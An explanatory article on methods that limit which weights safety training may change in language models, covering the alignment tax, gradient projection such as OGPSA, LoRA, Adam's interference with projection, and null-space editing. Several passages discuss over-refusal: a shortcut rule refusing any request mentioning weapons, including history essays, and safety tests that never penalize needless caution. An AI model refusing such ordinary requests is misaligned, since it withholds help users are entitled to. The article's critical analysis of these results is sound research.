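# Constraining which parameters a safety intervention may change

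## Safety training and the choice of which weights it may change

Safety training changes a language model so that it declines harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Standard safety training can change every parameter in the model. Some methods restrict the changes to certain parameters, or to certain combinations of them, to try to preserve the model's other abilities. Most of the direct evidence on these methods comes from open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

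### Weights, gradients and updates

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns one list x, the activations from earlier in the network, into another list, Wx. Almost all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model are entries in these matrices.

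Training reduces a loss, a number that falls as the model's outputs come closer to what the trainer wants. The gradient g of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient: θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is all the weights together and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. An update is the change in the weights over one step or a whole training run. Fine-tuning applies the same steps to a model that has already done most of its learning, usually with far fewer examples. A safety edit is the update that results from fine-tuning on examples that concern safety.

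Under that formula, training changes any weight whose adjustment would lower the loss, whether or not the weight is related to safety. This includes weights the model also uses for arithmetic or French.

### Three ways to train refusal

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three common forms of safety training. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with written refusals. The loss is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to request x. Training raises the probability of the written refusal token by token. It starts from the existing model, but the loss has no term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

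*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on two responses to each request, a preferred one y₊ and a dispreferred one y₋. The quantity s(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) measures how much more probable a response has become than it was under a fixed reference model π₀, normally the model before this stage. The loss is −log σ(β(s(y₊) − s(y₋))), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. Its gradient pushes the probability of y₊ up and that of y₋ down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

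The remaining form is reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a scorer rewards them. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers refuse a harmful request and earn 1, and two comply and earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far one batch can shift the probabilities. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO with a safety scorer it had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. One weakness of GRPO is that when every answer in a group is unsafe, the model has no differences in reward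 to learn from. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, addressed this by adding a safety instruction to the prompt during training and removing it for testing.

The choice among these forms of safety training affects the side effects even when all the weights may change. Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on safety data alone. Supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts from 40 percent to almost nothing, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 71.2 to 60.4 percent. DPO cut jailbreak success only to 16 percent, and mathematics accuracy fell less, to 66.4 percent.

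### The alignment tax

The loss of general capability caused by safety training is called the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised the concern early in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, though their own intervention, a long prompt of example conversations, did little harm to their larger models' capabilities and helped with coding. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 scored lower on several reading-comprehension and translation tests after OpenAI trained it on human preferences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after it.

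Much of the recent work was prompted by a result on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of "thinking" and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before the answer. Reasoning accuracy below is the average over three tests of mathematics and science, and the harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

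| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but it then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost accuracy on the science test after training on either dataset. One of them, LIMO32B, lost eight points with SafeChain and got no safer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable.

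Later work has not confirmed that, at least not at the original size of the safety tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected the training data, because other models or people had written the refusals and the reasoning in them in a style foreign to the model being trained. Training the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 on the DirectRefusal dataset cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5. When the model first reworded the same examples itself, accuracy fell only to 48.7, and the share of safe responses was 96.3 percent instead of 99.5. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy was 68.4 before safety training, 47.0 after training on the original data and 60.1 after training on the reworded data. On another safety dataset, STAR-1, rewording recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost, so the style of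 the data is probably not the full explanation. Still, rewording DirectRefusal removed about three quarters of the smaller model's loss without restricting which weights could change.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, left DirectRefusal unchanged and restricted the update instead, which also removed most of the tax in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues favour restricting the update, but they grant that interference between safety and capability in the weights is only one cause of the tax. The others they list are badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the tests.

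Whether the tax is inevitable depends partly on how it is defined. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, which is zero if performance doesn't drop, so whether there is a tax has to be measured. This definition seems better. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also finds reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but no reason to assume a loss. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports safety training with no tax. Part of its evidence is that the model's internal states on 300 ordinary prompts barely moved in a two-dimensional projection, but such a projection could hide large changes.

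### Directions, rank and permitted updates

If a model has only two weights, every setting of them is a point on a sheet of paper, and every update is an arrow. A direction is a way an arrow can point. A subspace is everything reachable by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the starting point, and two that don't lie along the same line give the whole sheet. Two arrows are orthogonal when they are at a right angle, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

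Suppose that skill at arithmetic depends only on east–west movement, and that the safety gradient gives a step of three units east and four north, (3, 4). Removing the eastward part leaves (0, 4), which doesn't affect arithmetic but slows safety training. For small steps, the trimmed step lowers the safety loss by only 16/25 as much as the full one. If the original step were (5, 0), removing the eastward part would leave nothing. How much a constraint slows safety training in a real model therefore depends on how far safety and capability share directions.

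The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. A two-by-two weight matrix, for example, turns a circle of input points into an ellipse. Singular value decomposition breaks this transformation into a rotation, a stretch along two perpendicular axes and another rotation (with a reflection in some cases). The singular values are the two stretch factors. If exactly one of them is zero, the ellipse collapses to a line segment, and the matrix has rank one because all its outputs lie on a single line. Real weight matrices have thousands of axes. For unrestricted refusal training of a 14-billion-parameter model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman put the stable rank of the update, a count that discounts small singular values, at roughly 40 to 100 in most layers.

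Each kind of constraint defines a set of permitted updates. Gradient projection permits only updates orthogonal to a protected subspace. In Sun and colleagues' version, gradients on small samples of ordinary tasks (the reference data) span that subspace. A related approach records the input activations x that ordinary text produces at a given weight matrix W and permits a change ΔW only if ΔWx = 0 for all of them, so that (W + ΔW)x equals Wx. The change can therefore act only on the null space, which consists of the input directions along which the recorded activations have no component.

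Freezing lets training change chosen weights and holds all the others fixed. If a model's only two weights were the axes of a sheet of paper, freezing one would restrict training to a line parallel to the other's axis. Gradient masking applies a similar rule to each example, so that only some training texts can change a given weight.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) permits any weight update ΔW of the form (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a scaling constant. The rank of the update cannot exceed r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a limit of rank one reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 8,192. These updates do not form a subspace, since two rank-one matrices can have a sum of rank two. The limit also does not protect any particular direction, so training can change whichever few directions lower the loss most, including ones the model uses for arithmetic.

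Orthogonal fine-tuning can change a weight matrix W only by multiplying it by a rotation R, giving RW. This preserves the lengths of W's columns and the angles between them, but it does not limit the size of the rotation. In two dimensions, for example, a half-turn is allowed, and it flips the sign of every weight.

Projection and the null-space approach need a sample of what they are meant to protect. LoRA and rotations don't need a sample, but they rely on a guess that safety edits of a certain form do little harm.

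### Penalties and mixed data

Those are hard limits, which rule out a forbidden update however much it would improve safety. Two more common safeguards penalize change instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages drift in the model's outputs. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses that the model under training writes, multiplied by a coefficient β. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, and *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss. DPO includes it implicitly, because Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from a reward with a KL penalty. The value of β varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 for its reasoning model and replaced the reference model π₀ with the latest version of the model under training every 400 steps.

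The penalty measures drift only on the training prompts and does not act directly on the weights. If those prompts are all harmful requests, a decline in algebra does not increase the penalty. Latif and colleagues used a counterpart that acts on the weights, pulling each one back towards its starting value in proportion to the distance it has moved.

The other safeguard is to mix ordinary text or tasks into the safety examples, so that losing general ability raises the loss. Ouyang and colleagues combined both safeguards in one objective, reward minus β times the KL term plus γ times the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text. The added text removed much of the tax without lowering human raters' judgments of the answers. Mixing in general data has worked less well for refusal training. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone lowered the score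 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a broad knowledge test from 54.5 to 9.3 percent. Adding three general examples for every safety example raised the score to 63.4 percent, but jailbreak success rose back to 15.3 percent, not far below the untouched model's 18.3 percent.

Sun and colleagues object that both safeguards shrink or discourage change without removing the part of the safety update that causes the damage. The objection is fair, but a hard limit does not protect any ability that its designer left out.

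### Three promises

Advocates of constraints hope that the model will keep its other capabilities, shortcut solutions will become impossible, and the edit will be easier to undo. These benefits often appear together, but none guarantees another.

Preserving capability is the easiest goal to meet without improving safety, because an edit that has no effect does no harm. In a low-rank training run by Xie and colleagues on the original DirectRefusal data, reasoning accuracy went from 57.8 to 58.0, while the share of safe responses stayed at 38.3 percent.

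A shortcut solution is a change that lowers the training loss without producing the intended behaviour. For example, a model might learn to refuse every request that mentions a weapon, including requests for history essays. Such a crude rule may need very few directions in the weights and not affect algebra, in which case the constraint would allow it and the mathematics score would not reveal it. Learning to judge each request on its merits, however, may need some of the directions that the constraint blocks.

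Mou and colleagues describe low-rank adapters as "plug-and-play" safety patches. Storing an edit in a small separate file makes it easier to remove, but this is mostly a convenience, since anyone with a copy of the old weights can reverse any edit by loading them. Being easy to remove also doesn't change what an adapter does while it is in place, and one that ruins arithmetic is as easy to remove as a good one. An edit that spares arithmetic may be hard to separate out once it is merged into the weights and later training has built on it. When anyone can download a model, someone who wants the refusals gone can also take advantage of an edit that is easy to undo.

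## Projecting safety gradients away from capability gradients

Gradient projection comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without catastrophic forgetting, in which later training erases what the network learned from earlier tasks. In February 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed treating the alignment tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting, with general ability as the old task and safety as the new one. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), removes the part of each safety gradient that would change the loss on small samples of ordinary tasks.

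### Origins in continual learning

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, a method that stores some examples from every past task. Before each training step, GEM computes the gradient of the loss on each past task's examples and takes its inner product with the new task's gradient. If the inner product is zero or more, a small training step on the new task should not raise that past task's loss. If any inner product is negative, GEM replaces the new task's gradient with the closest vector that has no negative inner product with any past task's gradient.

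One test of GEM had 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A network trained with GEM finished with an average accuracy of 86 percent, against 53 percent for the same network trained without it. Accuracy on the earlier tasks rose by 5 points on average as training went on, because GEM allows changes that help an old task. The drawback is extra computation, since every step needs a fresh gradient for every past task.

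*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which stores gradients instead of data. At the end of each task, OGD saves the gradient of the network's correct-class output with respect to the weights for each of 200 examples. In later training, it removes the part of each update that lies along the saved gradients, whether that part would help or harm the earlier tasks. OGD uses gradients of outputs because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on examples the network already fits well, and so carries little information about what to protect.

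OGD's protection is only local, because the gradients it records at the end of the old task drift as a real network continues training. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates weakened the method. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting where these gradients stay fixed during training.

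OGD also needs a lot of memory for large models. As *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out, its memory use grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would take up 1.4 trillion numbers. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) reduced the memory needed in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is a sum of terms δxᵀ, one per example, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. The gradient always lies in the span of the inputs, so their method (GPM) stores only the main input directions for each layer.

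### How OGPSA computes a step

OGPSA goes back to gradients of the whole model but keeps only two. Sun and colleagues used 200 general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset to represent helpfulness, and 200 questions with correct answers from HaluEval, a dataset about hallucination, to represent truthfulness. For DPO, each example also has a worse answer to compare with the better one.

The method first computes g₁ and g₂, the gradients of the model's loss on the two reference sets. The Gram–Schmidt procedure then turns them into two orthogonal unit vectors, u₁ and u₂. It divides g₁ by its length to get u₁, subtracts from g₂ the part that lies along u₁, and scales the remainder to length one to get u₂. If almost nothing remains, the two gradients are nearly parallel and the method keeps only u₁. The vectors it keeps are the columns of the matrix U.

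Each training step then computes the safety gradient g as usual and replaces it with

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

Here Uᵀg is two numbers, the components of g along u₁ and u₂, and U(Uᵀg) is the part of g that lies in the plane they span. Each step changes the weights by −ηg̃. Because the reference gradients change as the weights move, OGPSA recomputes U every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, three passes of supervised fine-tuning take about 234 steps, so OGPSA computes U eight times.

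Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (−3, 4), the capability gradient is (2, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary step moves the weights by (0.3, −0.4). To a first approximation, a loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with the step, so the capability loss rises by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the safety loss changes by −3 × 0.3 + 4 × (−0.4) = −2.5. Projection removes the first entry of the safety gradient, leaving (0, 4), so the step becomes (0, −0.4). To the same approximation, this step leaves the capability loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by 1.6.

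A small step orthogonal to the reference gradients leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all such steps of the same length, the one directly against the projected safety gradient lowers the safety loss most. The proof splits the safety gradient g into a part inside the protected subspace, which the reference gradients span, and a part g⊥ outside it. A permitted direction v is orthogonal to the inside part, so the slope of the safety loss along v is the inner product of g⊥ and v. If v has length one, this slope is at least −‖g⊥‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it reaches that value only when v points directly against g⊥. The result requires g⊥ to be non-zero and applies only to small steps and the chosen reference losses.

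### Removing help along with harm

If the safety gradient in the example were (3, 4), the ordinary step would be (−0.3, −0.4), which would lower the capability loss by 0.6 and the safety loss by 2.5. OGPSA would still remove the first entry. The capability loss would then stay the same and the safety loss would fall by only 1.6, so the projection would make both results worse. GEM would leave this gradient unchanged because its inner product with the capability gradient is positive. If the safety gradient were (−3, 4), GEM would make the same correction as OGPSA.

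Removing changes in both directions makes more sense for OGD, which protects a network's outputs, because any change to a correct answer is a risk. OGPSA protects losses, and a lower loss on ordinary tasks is welcome. One argument for OGPSA's stricter rule is that its reference sets are tiny, so an apparent gain on 200 examples may not extend to other text.

Two methods address the reverse problem of keeping a model safe while a customer fine-tunes it for another task. Both correct a gradient only when the safety and customer gradients conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) projects the customer's gradient away from the safety gradient when their inner product is negative, then adds a multiple of the safety gradient to the step. *NeuronGuard* (2026) picks at random which of the two gradients to correct, so that the correction doesn't always fall on the same objective.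 It reports conflict in a large fraction of training steps. If conflict is as common in safety training, rules that project only on conflict would often give the same step as rules that always project.

The continual-learning results don't show which rule is better. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. After training on all five, accuracy on the first version was 79.5 percent with OGD and 85.5 percent with A-GEM, a later variant of GEM, compared with 60.6 percent with no protection. OGD was slightly more accurate than A-GEM on the second version. Sun and colleagues compare OGPSA with GPM but not with a rule that acts only when gradients conflict.

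### Results and the average gain

Sun and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. They tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and both in sequence. The table gives their results for Qwen after both stages. The first four tests measure refusal of harmful requests or resistance to jailbreaks. The others include SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (broad knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and AdvGLUE (language understanding with misleading wording).

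Sun and colleagues summarize such results in one number, "Avg. Gain". They give no formula for it, but their numbers match the mean percentage change in score from the original model across the ten tests. On Qwen, OGPSA raises it from 33.98 to 42.74. The last column shows how much each test adds to that 8.8-point rise.

| Test | Original Qwen | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA | Part of rise in Avg. Gain |
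|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | −0.3 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | −1.4 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 0.0 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 0.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 7.5 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | 0.1 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | −0.2 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 1.9 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | 0.1 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 0.7 |

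About 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.53 to 3.03 percent. The original model scored only 3.33 percent on it, so a gain of one percentage point on SimpleQA counts 22 times as much as the same gain on MMLU. The twelve-point recovery on IFEval is a much larger change in what the model can do, but it adds only 1.9 points.

On Llama, the average gain depends even more on SimpleQA. Adding OGPSA raises Avg. Gain from 19.74 to 32.98, but SimpleQA alone contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole rise. Averaged over the other nine tests, the gain falls from 31.4 to 28.6, mainly because refusal of toxic WildChat requests drops from 59.4 to 45.8 percent. Llama's SimpleQA score ends at 3.28 percent, well above the original model's 1.90. Projection is supposed to keep an ability unchanged, so something else probably affects this score, perhaps how willing the model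 is to attempt an answer.

The IFEval results are more persuasive. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's score from 64.33 to 51.94, while OGPSA kept it at 63.96, with most of the safety scores staying within about two points. On Llama, OGPSA recovered 14 of the 24 points lost. AdvGLUE scores also improved, by 5 points on Qwen and 9 on Llama. The tables give one score per setting and no spread across runs, but these differences are large compared with the few points IFEval scores change when Sun and colleagues vary the size of the reference sets.

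The usual replay method, which mixed 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback examples into training, kept much less of the safety training than OGPSA. On Qwen, replay did less well than OGPSA, scoring 56.93 on IFEval and 73.16 on StrongReject, where OGPSA scored 97.14. On Llama, replay scored slightly higher than OGPSA on IFEval (59.15 against 57.67), but the model refused only 17.6 percent of toxic WildChat requests, close to the untrained model's 15.8 percent.

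None of the four safety tests penalizes refusing too much. XSTest contains both unsafe requests and safe requests that look dangerous, but Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe ones. A model that became needlessly cautious could score well on all four tests, and only the capability tests might reveal the problem.

### Which reference directions matter

Sun and colleagues ran ablations that changed one part of OGPSA at a time, and the results help explain why it works. The table below shows the results for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen. The original model scored 3.33 on SimpleQA and 64.33 on IFEval.

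| Reference data | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.79 | 57.30 | 90.48 |
| UltraFeedback only | 1.16 | 58.04 | 91.60 |
| HaluEval only | 3.70 | 62.85 | 86.09 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.49 | 63.40 | 88.60 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.61 | 63.03 | 87.43 |
| Both, never refreshed | 1.02 | 58.04 | 89.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) only | 3.44 | 60.63 | 91.23 |

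Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference data should match the abilities to be preserved. Their DPO results partly support this, since protecting the HaluEval direction helped SimpleQA scores much more than protecting the UltraFeedback direction alone, which had little effect. The supervised results fit less well, because HaluEval, which was chosen for truthfulness, preserved instruction following far better than UltraFeedback did. Also, with only mathematics problems as reference data, the score on factual questions ended slightly above the original model's.

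One possible explanation is that refusal training makes direct answers less likely in general, and that the gradient from almost any set of questions with answers contains this common direction. Removing that direction from the safety gradient would then protect several abilities at once. This does not explain why UltraFeedback, which also contains many answers, helped so little in supervised training.

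Refreshing the subspace clearly matters, since computing U only once, at the start, gave almost the same SimpleQA and IFEval scores as no projection. The directions to protect seem to change within a couple of hundred steps, so a fixed U would become outdated, as OGD's stored gradients do on a smaller scale.

In DPO, refreshing more often also made Qwen safer. Its StrongReject score was 63.60 without projection, 72.64 with a refresh every five steps and 80.59 with a refresh every two. However, its IFEval score fell to 59.89 when refreshing every two steps. The steepest-descent result does not explain the safety gain, because removing part of a gradient can only slow the immediate fall in the safety loss. Resistance to jailbreaks at test time may depend on something other than how far that loss has fallen.

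The amount of reference data mattered less. In DPO, IFEval scores for 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples per direction were 61.18, 64.33, 61.92 and 63.40, with no steady trend. Differences of two or three points on this test are therefore weak evidence. Scores can differ even for the same setting. The HHH score for supervised OGPSA on Qwen is 89.97 in the main comparison and 87.07 in the ablations.

Sun and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen models. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO lowered IFEval from 22.55 to 16.08, and OGPSA brought it back to 22.37. At 3 billion, DPO reduced performance by only about two points, so there was little to recover. They have not tested models larger than 8 billion parameters.

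OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary supervised training and 4 hours 5 minutes for replay. It processed only 11 percent more text than ordinary training but took 61 percent longer, so much of the extra time probably goes to handling gradients as large as the model itself. Each stored direction for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

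GPM came closer to OGPSA than their Avg. Gain scores suggest. After supervised training on Qwen, GPM had an Avg. Gain of 32.64 and OGPSA 39.06, but the gap in their SimpleQA scores (1.06 against 3.61 percent) accounts for more than all of that difference. GPM also refused more of the toxic WildChat requests (61.6 against 57.6 percent). On IFEval, GPM scored 61.92 and OGPSA 63.03, so GPM, a 2021 method that protects layer inputs, also recovered most of the lost instruction following.

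### How Adam can undo the projection

The argument for projection depends on the weights moving in exactly the direction of the projected gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which change that direction. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by −ηm/√v (with a tiny constant added to √v to avoid division by zero). This makes weights with small gradients move further, and weights with large gradients less far, than they would under plain gradient descent.

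Adam can undo the projection because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the capability gradient is (1, 2) and the safety gradient is (1, −3). Projection turns the safety gradient into (2, −1), which is orthogonal to (1, 2). On Adam's first step, m/√v is the sign of each weight's gradient, here (1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is (−0.1, 0.1) and the capability loss rises by 0.1. The unprojected gradient has the same signs, so it would give the same first step. The earlier example avoids this problem only because its capability gradient lies along one axis, so projection sets one entry to zero and Adam keeps it at zero.

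In a real model, the damage depends on how much gradient sizes vary across the weights. If the sizes were similar, Adam would scale every entry by about the same amount, and the step would stay nearly orthogonal to the protected directions.

Saha and Roy (2023) ran into this problem in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* when they trained one agent on three Atari games in turn. Earlier projection methods had used plain gradient descent. When Saha and Roy passed projected gradients to Adam instead, the agent forgot the old games, much as it did with no protection. They solved this by letting Adam compute its step from the ordinary gradient and projecting that step just before changing the weights.

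Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* that if projection removes a fraction α of the gradient along a protected direction, v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, also shrinks there. This makes Adam's steps in that direction larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − α). For α = 1/2 the predicted factor is 2, and they measured 2.14 in a 256-million-parameter model. When they trained on eight kinds of text in turn, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with projected gradients in both of Adam's averages, and 9.1 with v computed from the original gradient instead.

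However, when successive tasks had strongly overlapping gradients, that change caused more forgetting than no protection, unless the projection strength also adapted to the overlap. The doubling also doesn't carry over directly to OGPSA, because OGPSA removes the whole component (α = 1), and the formula has no finite value at α = 1.

The OGPSA paper's pseudocode projects the gradient and then takes a plain gradient step. The training commands in *OGPSA*, the code repository of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, use AdamW for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The repository's instructions do not state whether the projection comes before or after AdamW's rescaling. If the code projects first, as in the pseudocode, the steps behind the published results were not exactly orthogonal to the reference gradients, and the proof as written does not apply to them. The measured improvements would still stand,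 but they would come from a looser constraint than the one in the theory.

The running average m is a further complication because it combines gradients that OGPSA projected with different versions of U. With Adam's usual setting, m keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step. When U changes every five steps, as in DPO, gradients projected with earlier versions still make up about 59 percent of m just before the next change. When U changes every 30 steps, that share is about 4 percent.

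Projecting Adam's final step, as Saha and Roy do, solves both problems for the current U, but the projected step may no longer lower the safety loss. For example, if the capability gradient is (1, 2) and the safety gradient is (1, 3), Adam's first step at a learning rate of 0.1 is (−0.1, −0.1). Projection turns it into (−0.04, 0.02), which leaves the capability loss unchanged but raises the safety loss by 0.02. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, 2026) avoid this mismatch by measuring both step lengths and angles with the Fisher information matrix, so that the rescaling is part of the definition of a right angle. This matrix describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's predictions. Their tests used small image-recognition tasks. When Hu and colleagues tried the method on language models with strongly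 overlapping tasks, it lowered the forgetting score only from 13.2 to 12.8.

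## Confining updates to directions that ordinary inputs do not use

OGPSA holds the losses on its reference sets steady, but only for small steps. A stricter condition requires each weight matrix's outputs on a sample of ordinary inputs to stay unchanged. An update of any size that meets this condition in every layer leaves the model's behaviour on that sample unchanged.

### The null-space condition

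Suppose a developer runs ordinary text through a model and records the input to one weight matrix W at every token, storing these inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If safety training adds Δ to W, the outputs change from WK to WK + ΔK. They stay the same exactly when ΔK = 0, which means that every row of Δ is orthogonal to every recorded input. Δ does not need to be small. The argument also extends through the whole network, because if one layer's outputs are unchanged, the next layer receives the same inputs as before, and this continues up to the final probabilities.

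To enforce the condition, a method has to find the directions that no recorded input uses. K can have hundreds of thousands of columns, so methods work with KKᵀ, a square matrix with only as many rows as one input has entries. For any unit vector x, xᵀKKᵀx is the sum of the squared components of all the recorded inputs along x, so it is zero only if no input has a component in that direction. KKᵀ has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is this sum. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero therefore span the unused directions, which are called the null space. If these eigenvectors are the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Multiplying an update Δ by P gives the permitted update, ΔP.

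A two-by-two case shows the effect. Let the recorded inputs be (1, 0) and (2, 0), and let

W = [2, 1; 0, 3] and Δ = [0.4, −0.2; 0.3, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. KKᵀ is [5, 0; 0, 0], so the second direction is unused, P is [0, 0; 0, 1] and

ΔP = [0, −0.2; 0, 0.5].

Projection has set the first column of the update to zero. That column multiplies the first entry of the input, which is the only nonzero entry in ordinary inputs here. For the input (1, 0), the output of W therefore stays at (2, 0) after the projected update, while the full update would change it to (2.4, 0.3). A harmful request might produce the input (1, 2), for which the projected update changes the output from (4, 6) to (3.6, 7).

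GPM, the 2021 method that removes each layer's main input directions from the gradient, does nearly the same thing, since removing the used directions leaves the unused ones. The methods differ mainly in the cutoff between used and unused directions.

### From image recognition to editing facts

In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) applied the condition to image classifiers that learn tasks in sequence. Their method, Adam-NSCL, already used an approximate null space. It keeps the directions whose singular values are within a fixed multiple of the smallest one, according to *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning.

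The approximation allows some forgetting. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that Adam-NSCL lost an average of 3.0, 3.7 and 7.2 points on earlier tasks in three image benchmarks. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that only penalizes changes to important weights, lost about as much. Adam-NSCL's overall accuracy on these benchmarks was four to seven points higher, but not because it forgot less.

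*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the condition to knowledge editing in language models, which changes individual facts in a model without retraining it. It treats one matrix in each feed-forward block as a lookup table. The matrix's input encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games" and "was held in", and its output encodes the answer, such as "Paris". Earlier editing methods minimized the sum of the errors on the new facts and on the facts to be kept, which forced a compromise between the two. *AlphaEdit* drops the second error from the objective and projects the update instead. It estimates K from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and counts any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero.

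Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by teaching 2,000 false facts to Llama 3 8B. Afterwards the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT, the editor that AlphaEdit modifies. Accuracy on facts about related subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 percent with MEMIT, so projection prevented only some of the damage.

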